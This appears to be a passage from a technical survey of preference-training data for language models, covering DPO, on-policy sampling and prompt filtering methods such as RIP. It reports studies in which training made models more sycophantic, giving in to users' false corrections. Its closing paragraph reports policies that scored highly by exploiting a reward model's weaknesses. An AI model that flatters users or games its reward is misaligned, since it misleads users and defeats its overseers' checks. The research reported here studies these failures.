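Llama 3.1 8B gives in more than three times as often as Qwen3 32B, but using Llama as the chosen generator produced a less sycophantic model. The difference between the chosen and rejected generators' sycophancy rates mattered more than the chosen generator's own rate. That difference is still far from a perfect predictor, since the two small Llama models had almost equal rates and training on their responses still raised the trained model's rate to 21.9%. Larger Qwen models are both more capable and more sycophantic, so the effects of capability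 and sycophancy are hard to separate in that family. In the OLMo 2 pairs, the larger model is less sycophantic, and the trained model's rate still followed sycophancy rather than size.

Reversing the labels of the Qwen3 pairs lowered the rate to 0.6%, but this would not be a usable remedy because it also cut the model's accuracy on MMLU from 57.7% to 39.3%. Accuracy fell partly because the model's answers became so wordy that many reached the length limit before naming an option.

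Most of the effect seems to come from the comparison between responses. SFT on the chosen responses alone gave a rate of 21%, while six other methods that train on the contrast between good and bad responses gave rates at least as high as DPO's. The result also holds for another starting model. Tülu 3's official preference data, built by judging responses from a pool, lowered its SFT model's rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but took the responses from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the rate rose to 27%.

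The Olmo 3 pairs do not appear to teach sycophancy. Only 4% have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. By a judge model's labels, the chosen responses endorsed the user's position slightly less often than the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair accepted a false premise, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues then searched for the pairs responsible for the sycophancy. They compared the model's internal activations before and after DPO to find the direction in which its behaviour had changed, and ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between their responses matched that direction. Removing as many as 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, filtering out 30,000 pairs with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

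They also tried the opposite, selecting the 25,000 two-model pairs that should encourage sycophancy most. Training on these raised the sycophancy rate by less than 3 points compared with training on 25,000 random pairs, and it made no difference with Olmo 3's own training settings. The same selection method worked on an older dataset that did not come from two fixed generators. Most likely, nearly every two-model pair contributes a little to sycophancy.

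Curci and colleagues' formula shows how a dataset can teach a model something invisible in any single pair. Suppose 31% of the chosen responses and 29% of the rejected ones have some feature. The feature then predicts the label 51% of the time, and a reviewer who read a few hundred pairs would see nothing unusual. But in 125,000 pairs, those where only the chosen response has the feature outnumber those where only the rejected one does by about 2,500. That is roughly eleven times the standard deviation expected from chance, and training adds up small, consistent differences like this.

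Judge models and human reviewers rate pairs one at a time, so they can approve every example in a dataset that teaches an unwanted behaviour. Some checks have to cover the whole dataset, such as training a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses. Developers can also test the generators for unwanted traits before using them. Blank and colleagues recommend using generators with similar sycophancy rates, or having a judge choose among responses from a large pool of models. A pool did not fully solve the problem for Olmo 3. The judged pairs still raised the sycophancy rate from 12% to 21%, perhaps because the more capable models in the pool won more often and were also more sycophantic.

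The test also has to resemble the situations where the trait appears. When the user named a specific wrong option, the Olmo 3 SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time even before DPO, so such challenges left almost no room to detect an increase. A small trial run may also miss the effect. Training on 10,000 of the two-model pairs raised the rate only from 12.5% to 14.3%, while training on 100,000 raised it to 33%.

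## Should the responses come from the model being trained?

A developer can keep other models' habits out of the data by having the model being trained write both responses in every pair, which makes the data on-policy. On-policy data cost more than a public dataset because each new model needs new responses and labels. Studies define "on-policy" differently. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) counts any response from the SFT model or a later version as on-policy, while Lambert and colleagues call a Tülu 3 pair on-policy even if only one response came from the SFT model.

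### What a model gains from its own responses

On-policy pairs contain mistakes the model makes. Suppose a model picks the wrong formula 30% of the time at some point in a solution. If a rejected response contains that formula, training shifts probability from it to other options. If the rejected response comes from another model and contains a mistake that the model being trained makes only 0.01% of the time, eliminating that mistake would change just one solution in 10,000.

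On-policy responses also help keep a reward model accurate. Training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Labelling some of these responses and retraining the reward model on them corrects its errors before the policy can exploit them further. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023, collecting human comparisons in rounds and using the latest version of the model to write the next round's responses.

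*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* explains mathematically why DPO benefits from collecting new responses in each round of training. Training on the first batch of comparisons brings the policy closer to the best one. The updated policy is then more likely to generate the responses the best policy would give, which makes the next batch more informative. Let C measure how poorly the initial policy covers the best policy's responses. To reach an error of ε, a method that uses only the initial policy's responses needs about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while DPO with new responses in each round needs about C·log(1/ε). For an error of 0.01, that is 10,000C compared with 4.6C, ignoring constants.

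The proof assumes that the labels exactly follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, but no real judge's labels do. Each batch must also contain about C comparisons, and C can be enormous, so training in rounds does not help a model that starts too far from good responses. The same paper proves that training on responses chosen in advance for their coverage can reach the target in two rounds. In theory, then, the data need good coverage, and on-policy sampling is only one way to get it.

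### When a model's own responses are too poor

A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of producing at least one correct solution in eight attempts. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is only 8%, and the developer usually has to choose among eight wrong solutions. Comparing them can still be useful because the best may be better than the worst, but the comparison cannot supply a step that the model never writes.

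Early studies mostly favoured on-policy data, which is sampled from the model being trained. In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues concluded that methods using on-policy sampling generally work better, although Li and Khashabi note that the study's controlled setting differed from ordinary preference training. *3D-Properties* (2024) reported similar results for mathematics. DPO was most stable and scored highest when both responses in a pair came from the eight solutions sampled from the model for each problem.

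Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the answer depends on the model. They trained three models on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's own responses or the model's, and had the same small reward model label both kinds. They then ran a second round with either source. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| Source of responses | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 2.7B |
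|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on preferences, gained most from its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr first needed a round of training on responses from other models, after which its own responses became far more useful. Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own responses right after SFT, though its changes are so small that they may be noise.

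Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. The model first benefits from varied responses that show it what the judge prefers, and later from good responses close to its own. The researchers find the boundary between the stages by estimating whether the existing dataset or the current model is closer to an ideal source of responses. The Zephyr results fit this account, but variety may not be the reason. UltraFeedback's responses may have been better than Zephyr's at first and worse later.

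The type of task seems to matter as well. Li and Khashabi trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and grouped the AlpacaEval 2 questions by subject. Compared with off-policy data, on-policy data raised the score by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on programming, but lowered it by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Answer length did not explain the difference. However, each group contains few questions, and a judge model, rather than a program, scored even the mathematics answers.

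A good answer to a mathematics problem is easy to recognise, and a model that sometimes finds it can learn to find it more often. Creative writing has many good answers, and a single model may not explore enough of them. Overall, this model scored nearly the same whether it was trained on its own responses (27.3, on-policy) or on responses from other sources (27.9, off-policy).

*CroCo* (2026) favours on-policy data more strongly. It applied preference training to multilingual models using their own responses. For EuroLLM 9B, this beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. With responses from another model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. But aya-3B is a much smaller model, so quality could also explain the difference.

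### Rejecting only the model's own responses

Developers often take the chosen response from a stronger source and use the model's own response as the rejected one. Pan and colleagues (Theorem 4.5) show that if the chosen responses stay fixed and the model keeps writing new rejected ones as it trains, DPO does almost the same thing as SFT on the chosen responses.

For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

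−β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x)],

where m is the margin and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. When beta is small, m is close to zero and σ(−m) is close to ½, so every pair has about the same weight. The average of the rejected term is then zero, because the policy itself supplies the rejected responses:

Σ π(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

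To see why, suppose the policy gives answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. Rejecting A lowers A's logit by an amount proportional to 0.3, and rejecting B raises it by an amount proportional to 0.7. Since A is rejected 70% of the time and B 30%, the two effects are 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.7, and they cancel. Only the push towards the chosen responses remains. Including a smaller term, the whole loss behaves approximately like

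(β/2) · [SFT loss + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

The proof drops terms about as large as the KL term, so the SFT part of the result is more secure. The approximation also becomes less accurate as the margins grow.

When the current policy writes the rejected responses, the chosen responses do limit the policy. Suppose 60% of the chosen responses have some feature, compared with 30% of the reference model's. Replacing π_r with the current policy in Theorem 4.3 shows that, with beta at 0.1, training settles at a policy that has the feature in about 57% of its responses. By then, the rejected responses are so similar to the chosen ones that little is left to learn. If the reference model instead wrote all the rejected responses before training, Theorem 4.3 predicts a rate of almost 100%, because training keeps penalising responses that the policy has stopped giving.

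Pan and colleagues tested their theorem by training the Tülu 3 SFT model on the best responses from their earlier experiments, using either further SFT or DPO with new rejected responses. With UltraFeedback prompts, SFT scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 37.6, while scores on the other four benchmarks differed by less than a point. With Open Assistant 2, the AlpacaEval 2 scores were 18.7 for SFT and 19.0 for DPO. The scores are similar, as the theorem predicts, but this does not prove that the two models learned the same things, and the SFT runs used twice the learning rate.

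New rejected responses were not clearly better than old ones, either. When the researchers paired the same chosen UltraFeedback responses with fixed, low-quality ones instead, the AlpacaEval 2 score was about a point lower, at 36.5, but the other four scores were all higher. The TruthfulQA score, for example, was 62.2 rather than 58.0.

Always using the model's own responses as the rejected ones can do much more damage. *AIR* (2025) reports three experiments on the Tülu 3 SFT model with equal numbers of on-policy and off-policy responses. When either source could supply the chosen response, the trained model averaged 29.4 over three benchmarks. When the model's own responses were always chosen, the average was 23.4, and when they were always rejected, it was 15.9. The SFT model averaged 16.9 before this training, so always rejecting its own responses made it slightly worse.

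The paper suggests two reasons. If the preferred response always comes from the same source, the model being trained can learn that source's habits, as with pairs from two fixed generators. And if the model's own responses are always rejected, training keeps suppressing what it would normally write. Wang and colleagues also got their worst safety results when GPT-4o's responses were always preferred to the model's own.

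### Matching the reward model to the policy

Methods such as PPO always sample from the current policy, but their reward model is usually trained on older data. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the Tülu 3 SFT model with PPO. The SFT model averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks before this training, and the version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, as long as the reward model suited the policy.

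Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had different starting points. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, often failed to improve the policy at all. Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Tülu 3 SFT model descend from the same base model, so belonging to the same model family did not prevent the drop. A smaller KL penalty did not close the gap. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt results.

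The mismatch did not stop reward models from picking good responses from a fixed set. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with how well the model picked the best of 16 responses from the Tülu 3 SFT model. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers use a good reward model's published data and settings to retrain it from their own SFT model, instead of downloading it. The experiments give developers a reason to do this, but do not show why a shared starting point helps.

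### Collecting in rounds

In iterative DPO, a developer samples responses from the current model, labels them, trains on the pairs and repeats. This is suited to cases where the model already produces some good responses and the judge is cheap and reliable enough to use many times. Mathematics is a good example because a program can check the final answer. With human evaluators, each round takes time and money, so the rounds have to be fewer and larger.

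*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* reports experiments in which on-policy DPO improved steadily over successive rounds, while some existing methods got worse. It also warns that a model trained repeatedly with one AI judge can overfit to it. Song adds that poor responses from the current model can make training unstable and describes methods that filter them out before each update.

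Small traits can also grow from round to round. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted a trait in a model and then ran repeated cycles of DPO. When each cycle continued from the previous model, two of the traits grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly did not grow. Restarting gives up some of the accumulated training, but it is a simple precaution if nobody has checked the judge or the responses for unwanted traits.

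### Mixing the two sources

Mixing on-policy and off-policy pairs is a sensible default when a developer has a decent off-policy dataset and can generate some new responses. Li and Khashabi trained the Tülu 3 SFT model on equal numbers of each and got an AlpacaEval 2 score of 20.6, compared with 15.2 for on-policy pairs alone and 14.2 for off-policy pairs alone. All three runs used the same total number of pairs. Half and half was the best of the ratios they tried, and it also beat HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty on the model's own responses.

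They also tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own responses more varied. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the score from 26.9 to 26.2, and asking the model for different answers lowered it to 21.4. The mixture scored 29.4. But its responses had an average reward of −3.4, compared with −9.4 or less for the model's own varied responses, so the other models may have helped because their answers were better rather than because they were different. Keeping only the best 40% of the off-policy pairs improved the mixture further.

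A pair can also combine one on-policy response with one off-policy response. In *AIR*, these mixed pairs gave an average score 1.4 points higher than off-policy pairs and 2.6 points higher than on-policy pairs. In the Tülu 3 experiments, Lambert and colleagues likewise found that including the SFT model's responses improved the average result over off-policy data alone. For the prompts they reused from SFT, their final dataset has 19,444 mixed pairs and 96,911 fully off-policy pairs.

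Even a small share of responses from the model being trained can help if the rest of the data is good. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their UltraFeedback pairs. For each of these prompts, they sampled eight responses from the SFT model and used the one with the highest reward score as the chosen response, unless the existing chosen response scored higher. When the existing chosen responses were already good, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing 20% brought no further gain.

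When the chosen responses were poor, adding on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 25.8 to 27.7. The real gain may be smaller, because the paper seems to use the wrong baseline. The reward score it lists for these chosen responses is that of the medium-quality set, and the model trained on that set without on-policy data scored 26.7. The procedure can also improve the chosen response or make the two responses closer in quality, so it does not isolate the effect of their source. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work to warn that too much on-policy data can destabilise training, but they did not test more than 20%.

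### Reweighting old pairs

If new responses or labels are too expensive, a developer can use importance weighting to make an existing dataset resemble on-policy data. This gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate. If a type of response makes up 80% of the policy's outputs but only 20% of the dataset, each example of it gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A type that makes up 20% of the outputs and 80% of the dataset gets a weight of 0.25. After weighting, each type has the same share of the dataset as of the policy's outputs.

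Weighting whole responses is difficult because their probabilities are products over many tokens. If the policy gives each token in a 200-token response just 5% less probability than its source did, the response's weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. With weights this uneven, a few pairs could dominate training. Song describes several weighting methods. WPO weights each preference pair by how probable it is under the policy, TIS-DPO weights individual tokens, and WRPO combines weighted rewards from several sources of responses.

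Reweighting suits a dataset that already contains many responses close to the model's own. It cannot add examples of the model's new mistakes to the data, and it reduces the influence of good responses that the model rarely writes, which a weak model may need most. A simpler experiment by Li and Khashabi suggests that favoring responses the model is likely to write can be the wrong choice. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on subsets of UltraFeedback, selecting pairs either by how probable the responses were under the model or by their total reward score. For subsets of up to 40% of the data, selecting by reward score worked better.

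## What makes a prompt useful for preference training?

The experiments so far mostly varied the responses and kept the prompts the same, but a prompt limits what its responses can be. Suppose a user types "make it better" and attaches nothing. One response asks what "it" is, another invents a paragraph and improves it, and a third gives general writing tips. A judge has to mark one response as better, so the label records a guess about what the user wanted. A prompt can also be too easy. If every response to "What is 7 + 5?" is correct, the model can learn only an incidental preference from comparing them, such as one for a friendlier tone.

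*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compared the quality of prompts and responses in five public preference datasets. Llama 3.3 70B rated each prompt from "very poor" to "excellent", and a separate reward model scored the responses. In most of the datasets, the chosen responses scored higher when the prompts were better. An exception was a set of coding problems, where some "very poor" prompts left out information or contradicted themselves, but the responses still contained working code because the models had made reasonable assumptions. Bad prompts therefore often lead to bad responses, but not always, and several research groups now judge a prompt by its responses instead of its wording.

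### Filtering prompts by their worst response

In *R.I.P.*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) propose a filter called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). They sample up to 64 responses to each prompt from the model they are about to train and score them with a reward model called ArmoRM. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. In their best 8-billion-parameter run, they kept a prompt only if its rejected response scored above the dataset median and was longer than the median, and the gap between the chosen and rejected scores was below the median. They reason that even the lowest-scoring response to a clear prompt should be decent, while a vague prompt leads the model to guess differently each time, so the quality of its responses varies widely.

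In that run, the cut-offs were 0.126 for the worst score and 0.042 for the gap. The example below applies them to three prompts with invented scores, assuming all the rejected responses were long enough.

| Prompt | Best score | Worst score | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Explain to a 12-year-old how vaccines work" | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 | Keep |
| A fragment of film dialogue with no question | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Drop, worst score too low |
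| "Write a script to back up my server" | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.06 | Drop, gap too wide |

The film dialogue has the smallest gap, but only because every response to it is poor. The request for a backup script has the best single response in the table. Its responses may vary so much in quality because the user didn't say which operating system the server runs or what to back up.

Yu and colleagues applied the filter to 20,000 WildChat prompts and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. They tested the model on three benchmarks graded by judge models: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard (500 difficult user questions) and WildBench (1,024).

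| Prompts kept | Number | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| All | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Those a 405-billion-parameter judge called useful | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Those with a long, high-scoring worst response | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Those that also have a small gap (full RIP) | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

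Training on less than a quarter of the prompts gave much better results than training on all of them. When the researchers filtered a larger pool until 20,000 prompts had passed, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose only to 58.5. The method also worked on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which scored 70.5 on Arena-Hard after training on 40,000 unfiltered prompts and 82.9 after training on the 17,725 that passed.

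Filtering on the score and length of the worst response accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the gap condition removed another 2,224 prompts and raised each benchmark score by less than a point. The gap is also a weak indicator of whether a prompt makes sense. GPT-4 Turbo rated 31.6% of the original prompts as low quality. Filtering on the gap alone reduced that share to 26.5%, filtering on the worst response's score reduced it to 7.9%, and the full method reduced it to zero.

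RIP favors prompts with small gaps, whereas Geng and colleagues found that a wider gap helps up to a point. Both findings can hold because Geng and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed the models that wrote the responses, while RIP compares prompts with one another. Yu and colleagues also tried narrowing the gaps without removing any prompts, by replacing each rejected response with a somewhat better one from the same 64. The trained model's average ArmoRM score on held-out prompts rose from 0.1830 to 0.1842, compared with 0.1898 for RIP, so most of RIP's benefit came from removing prompts.

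The length condition is harder to justify. It removes even clear questions if they need only a one-line answer, and it removes requests that a model should refuse, because refusals are short. GPT-4 declined to answer 12.3% of the original prompts at least once in three attempts, but none of the prompts that passed the filter. A model trained only on the remaining prompts is therefore not trained to refuse, and Yu and colleagues did not test its safety. The filter did not make the model more verbose, however. Its AlpacaEval answers were about 4% shorter than those of the model trained on all the prompts.

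They also report that filtering HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two human-rated responses each, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.2 to 34.6. The only filter setting listed for that run is a minimum length for the rejected response, so the run does not test the conditions on the scores.

### Does RIP fail on other data?

Djuhera and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about HelpSteer3, a newer human-labelled dataset from NVIDIA. They trained SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three variants of the dataset and compared the models' average benchmark scores.

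| Pairs kept | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51.53 | 58.46 |
| "RIP-style" filter | 50.45 (−1.08) | 57.79 (−0.67) |
| Those in which a reward model also scored the chosen response higher | 52.25 (+0.72) | 58.83 (+0.37) |

However, their "RIP-style" filter kept pairs with a gap above the 60th percentile, which is the reverse of RIP's rule, and it set no minimum for the worst response. Of the three invented prompts, it would have favoured the backup script over the vaccine question. An appendix to the RIP paper reverses the inequality sign in some of the gap conditions, which may have caused the confusion. The test is therefore not evidence against RIP as Yu and colleagues describe it. The test's result agrees with one of their own, in which keeping only the half of the WildChat prompts with the largest gaps lowered the ArmoRM score on held-out prompts from 0.1831 to 0.1799.

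Djuhera and colleagues explain the drop by arguing that a large score gap does not guarantee a good signal if the labels are unreliable. This explanation works only if they ignored the sign of the gap. If they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, the chosen response almost certainly scored higher in the pairs with the largest gaps, so both filters kept pairs in the right order. The drop would then have come from the large gaps themselves or from discarding 60% of the data. Training on a random 40% of the pairs would help distinguish these two causes, but they did not include such a run in the comparison.

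The consistency filter may have helped because it corrects conflicts between some of HelpSteer3's human labels and the reward model's scores. These conflicts could not occur in RIP's main experiments, where ArmoRM both scored and labelled the WildChat responses, so the chosen response always had the higher score. A developer with human labels may need to check their consistency as well as the quality of the prompts.

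The papers' different benchmarks also limit the comparison. Djuhera and colleagues tested mostly on questions with known answers, while Yu and colleagues tested only on open-ended requests. Even a correct test of RIP on HelpSteer3 might have shown a smaller gain than Yu and colleagues found, because training on clearer prompts doesn't necessarily improve a model's mathematics.

Filtering by prompt quality can also distort the mix of tasks. When Djuhera and colleagues built a dataset, they first kept only prompts rated "good" or "excellent", and found that this left too few requests for information and reasoning problems. They later added about 3,000 prompts of these kinds that were rated only "average" but had high-scoring responses. The average benchmark score rose by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. These gains are large for 1.6% more data, so they may be partly due to chance, but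 they suggest that a mediocre prompt can be worth keeping if its task is scarce.

### Rewriting weak prompts

In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) repair vague prompts rather than discard them, which keeps what their writers wanted help with. They first sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by quality and sampled several responses to each from Llama 3 8B. Good prompts led to higher scores than poor ones for both the best and the worst response. Drawing more samples did not close the gap, so a poor prompt limits the quality of a preference pair before anyone labels it.

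They connect this to the factor σ(−margin), which scales each pair's gradient in DPO. A better prompt makes the chosen response a better target. It also makes the rejected response less obviously bad, so the comparison stays useful for longer. If the rejected response is gibberish, the model soon learns to separate it from the chosen one. By the time the margin reaches 4, σ(−margin) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, and the pair contributes almost nothing. A rejected response with a subtler flaw takes longer to separate, so its pair keeps more of its gradient weight.

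Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this argument assumes a large difference in reward-model scores leads to a large margin in DPO. The argument also shows only that a pair with a terrible rejected response soon stops contributing to training. Such a pair does no harm, so the argument cannot explain why removing prompts helped so much in the RIP experiments. Arbitrary labels are a more likely reason, because the model can't predict them from anything useful and they keep pushing it in random directions.

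To repair a prompt, the researchers have the model being trained write two responses to it, and ArmoRM scores them. If the lower score is under 0.13, GPT-4o rates the prompt from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and whether it is answerable, and explains each rating. GPT-4o then rewrites the prompt to address the problems, and the model writes two new responses. The process repeats up to three times. Feedback and rewriting cost about $0.0026 per prompt.

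They tried this on 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. With DPO, Llama 3 8B scored 18.8 on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the rewritten prompts, up from 11.9 with the originals. Mistral 7B gained less, rising from 13.0 to 14.6. Both models also improved with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. Llama rose from 15.9 to 20.3 and Mistral from 16.8 to 17.4.

To test whether any rewriting by GPT-4o would help, the researchers also had it rewrite every prompt once with the seven criteria and once without them. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 19.5 with the criteria and 16.2 without them, so GPT-4o's rewriting without the criteria produced more than half of the gain over the original prompts. Simple paraphrasing, however, lowered the score to 9.8, so new wording alone is not enough.

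Rewriting can make a prompt easier to answer by changing what it asks. Human reviewers found that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task. A standard estimate of how hard a prompt is to follow rose slightly after rewriting, so it probably didn't make the tasks easier overall.

Some of the gain may also depend on using ArmoRM both to select prompts for rewriting and to label the responses. When another reward model assigned the labels, rewriting raised Llama's score with DPO only from 11.7 to 13.9. When the model generated new responses in rounds, rewriting the prompts before each round added only 0.3 to 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 across three versions of the procedure, and some scores on other benchmarks fell. Lee and colleagues suggest that rewriting can do harm when a task requires a strict output format.

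It is also unclear how many prompts need rewriting. The paper describes the 0.13 threshold in one place as the cutoff for the top 30% of scores, which would mean rewriting most prompts, but elsewhere says that about 30% are rewritten. A stricter threshold made SimPO perform worse, perhaps because heavy rewriting makes the responses more alike.

Lee and colleagues also tested RIP, and on their data it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 11.9 to 8.6. RIP may have had fewer broken prompts to remove, because UltraFeedback draws its prompts from existing public datasets, while WildChat contains whatever people typed into a chatbot, including the fragments of film scripts and code that RIP is good at finding. If few prompts are broken, losing data can do more harm than removing those prompts does good.

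### Writing new prompts

Developers can also have a language model write new prompts. In the older method, Self-Instruct, the model is given a few example prompts and writes another like them. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) has the model reason first, listing what two example prompts have in common and planning a new prompt before writing it. Both examples come from the same category, such as programming or storytelling, because pairing different categories could produce unnatural mixtures.

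The researchers then apply a modified version of RIP. They generate 32 prompts from each pair of examples, sample responses to each prompt, and keep the prompt whose worst response scores highest, without considering the gap. Selecting within each set of 32 preserves the balance of topics, whereas a single cut-off for all prompts would keep more prompts from topics the reward model scores highly.

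They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each source of prompts. The scores are averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, each graded by two judge models.

| Source of prompts | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| People (WildChat) | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.7 |

Planning helped more than filtering. Filtering added 3.9 points for human-written prompts but only 0.8 for planned ones, and with the planned prompts it slightly lowered Arena-Hard scores under both judges. The researchers attribute the difference to human prompts being noisier, which would also explain why RIP did well on WildChat and badly on UltraFeedback. With online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new responses during training, the filtered synthetic prompts still scored higher than WildChat, 67.1 to 63.1.

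The examples for the synthetic prompts came from about 4,000 WildChat prompts that had already passed RIP, so the synthetic prompts were not independent of human ones. In the RIP paper, Yu and colleagues tested the effect of filtering the examples by having Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 20,000 prompts by the older method. Using examples that had passed RIP instead of unfiltered ones raised the trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 49.1 to 53.6. Filtering the new prompts as well raised that score to 60.2 but lowered the WildBench score from 44.8 to 42.5.

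### Choosing prompts whose responses differ

RIP favours prompts whose responses are close in quality. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, recommend prompts whose responses differ. They sample several responses to a prompt, score each with a reward model, and use the Bradley-Terry formula to predict p(y_i, y_j), the probability that response y_i beats response y_j. For every pair with probability p, the same two responses in the opposite order have probability 1 − p, so the average is always ½. Preference variance is the average squared distance from that value:

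PVar(x) = average of (p(y_i, y_j) − ½)² over all pairs with i ≠ j.

If a prompt has two responses whose scores differ by 0.2, the predictions are 55% and 45%, and the variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. If the scores differ by 3, the predictions are 95% and 5%, and the variance is about 0.20, out of a maximum of 0.25.

Guo and colleagues prove that a prompt's DPO gradient can be no larger than C · PVar^(1/3), where PVar is the prompt's preference variance and C depends on the model, beta and the length of the responses. The proof divides the pairs into those with predictions close to ½, which contribute little to the gradient, and the rest, which must be rare if the variance is small. Because of the cube root, the variance must fall to an eighth of its value to halve this limit. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it can identify prompts from which the model will learn little, but it can't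 guarantee that the model will learn anything good from a high-variance prompt.

The theorem also defines the variance using the policy's own implied rewards. These are all zero before DPO starts, so every prediction is ½ and the limit on the gradient is zero. Yet DPO does learn from its first step, because the labels come from outside the policy. A second theorem uses the variance under a fixed reward model, which a developer can measure, but adds error terms for how far the policy's implied rewards differ from that model's scores. Early in training, those terms can be large enough to make the limit uninformative. The theory is therefore a weak reason to adopt the method, and the experiments matter more.

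Guo and colleagues trained models on prompts from four datasets, including UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena conversations. Training on high-variance prompts gave better AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard results than training on random or low-variance prompts. Selecting prompts by variance also beat selecting them by reward gap, even when the scores came from a reward model with only 1 or 3 billion parameters. In a separate test with UltraFeedback's original labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance produced a better model than training on the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe these labels as human, but the scores came from GPT-4, so this result does not show that the method would cut human labelling costs by 90%.

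RIP and preference variance conflict partly because they measure different things. For example, two prompts might each have 64 responses, with good responses scoring 3 points more than bad ones. The first prompt has 63 good responses and one bad one, and the second has 32 of each. The gap between the best and worst response, which RIP uses, is 3 for both prompts. But only 3% of the possible pairs for the first prompt contain a good and a bad response, so its preference variance is about 0.006. For the second prompt, 51% of pairs do, and the variance is about 0.10, or 16 times as high. RIP's gap may therefore be wide because of a single unusually bad response, which has little effect on preference variance.

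The two methods still conflict on the second prompt, which RIP would tend to drop and preference variance would keep. Its usefulness probably depends on why the responses differ. A pair teaches the model to avoid a mistake if half the responses solve a clear problem and half make that mistake, but it teaches little if half merely happen to guess what a vague user meant. RIP sets a minimum for the worst response's score to exclude vague prompts, but this can also exclude clear problems that the model often fails. One could test this explanation by comparing high-variance with low-variance prompts, separately for clear and vague prompts.

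### Are difficult prompts useful?

A low score can mean that a prompt is broken, as RIP assumes, or that the model has something to learn from it, as Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters with PPO at ByteDance. Adding five million prompts on mathematics, programming, creative writing and following instructions to their initial one million did not help. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

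To find out why, the researchers looked at the scores from their reward model, which compares a response with a reference answer and gives 0.5 when the two are equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, meaning that the model rated them better than the reference. When the researchers read the responses, they found that many were actually worse and had scored highly by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. This was more common and more severe at higher scores.

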